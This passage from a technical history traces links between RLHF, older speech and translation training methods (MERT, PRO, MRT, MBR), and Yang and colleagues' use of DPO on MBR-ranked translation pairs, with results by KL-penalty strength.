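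One reason Ziegler and colleagues learned rewards from people was a warning from research on summarisation rather than translation. They quote a 2017 study by Paulus and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning on a single metric such as ROUGE can make summaries worse.

### Possible reasons for the gaps

None of these papers explains why it leaves out the older work, so any explanation is an inference. Differences in vocabulary may be part of the reason. The translation papers that the OpenAI teams cite mostly describe training as reinforcement learning, with policies and rewards, while MERT and PRO come from work on "tuning" feature weights.

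The change of model type is an equally plausible explanation. $D$ and I-smoothing act on Gaussians, and PRO adjusts weights in a linear score, so none of them could be applied directly to GPT-2. MRT helps to separate the two explanations because it was used to train neural networks but was described in terms of risk instead of reward. Its absence from the reference lists favours the vocabulary explanation, though a single paper is weak evidence.

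Speech researchers published largely at their own conferences, which could explain why their work is missing. Separate conferences explain the missing translation work less well, since the OpenAI teams did read some translation papers. The purpose also differed, since MERT and discriminative speech training need a correct output for every input, while Ziegler's team wanted to train on tasks where such data were missing or insufficient.

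### DPO returns to translation

Yang and colleagues applied DPO to translation within months of its introduction. They used it to avoid the computation required for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which compares many translations of every sentence. The team included Bill Byrne, who had published on MBR for speech recognition in 2000 and for translation in 2004.

They applied MBR once, to create training data:

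1. Sample 8 to 32 translations of each source sentence from the model.
2. Score each translation by its average BLEURT similarity to the others.
3. Form pairs from the ranking and train the model on them with DPO.

The procedure needs no reference translations or human judgements. On a Chinese–English news test, a model with 7.1 billion parameters scored 60.3 BLEURT with beam search and 63.4 when MBR was used to choose among 32 translations. After DPO, it scored 63.9 with beam search alone. Its score on COMET, which was not used in training, rose from 77.0 to 78.7.

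The choice of pairs mattered here too. With 32 samples per sentence, pairing the best translation with the worst gave 63.9 BLEURT, but pairing neighbours in the ranking gave only 60.4. Leaving gaps between the paired ranks raised the score to 62.9. Hopkins and May had discarded near ties from PRO for a similar reason.

The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, determined whether the gain extended to metrics other than BLEURT. The next table shows results from runs on the same test with eight samples per sentence.

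| $\beta$ | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

Setting $\beta = 0.3$ gave the highest BLEURT score but lowered BLEU by 4.6 points and COMET by 3.5. Yang and colleagues noticed that models trained with a small $\beta$ produced repetitive text. Setting $\beta = 0.9$ improved all three metrics. They did not ask people to judge the translations, but relied on an earlier study in which human judges had found that MBR with BLEURT improved quality.

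From 2025, speech and translation teams also began using GRPO, and the Fun-ASR developers noted that it resembles speech recognition's minimum word error rate training.
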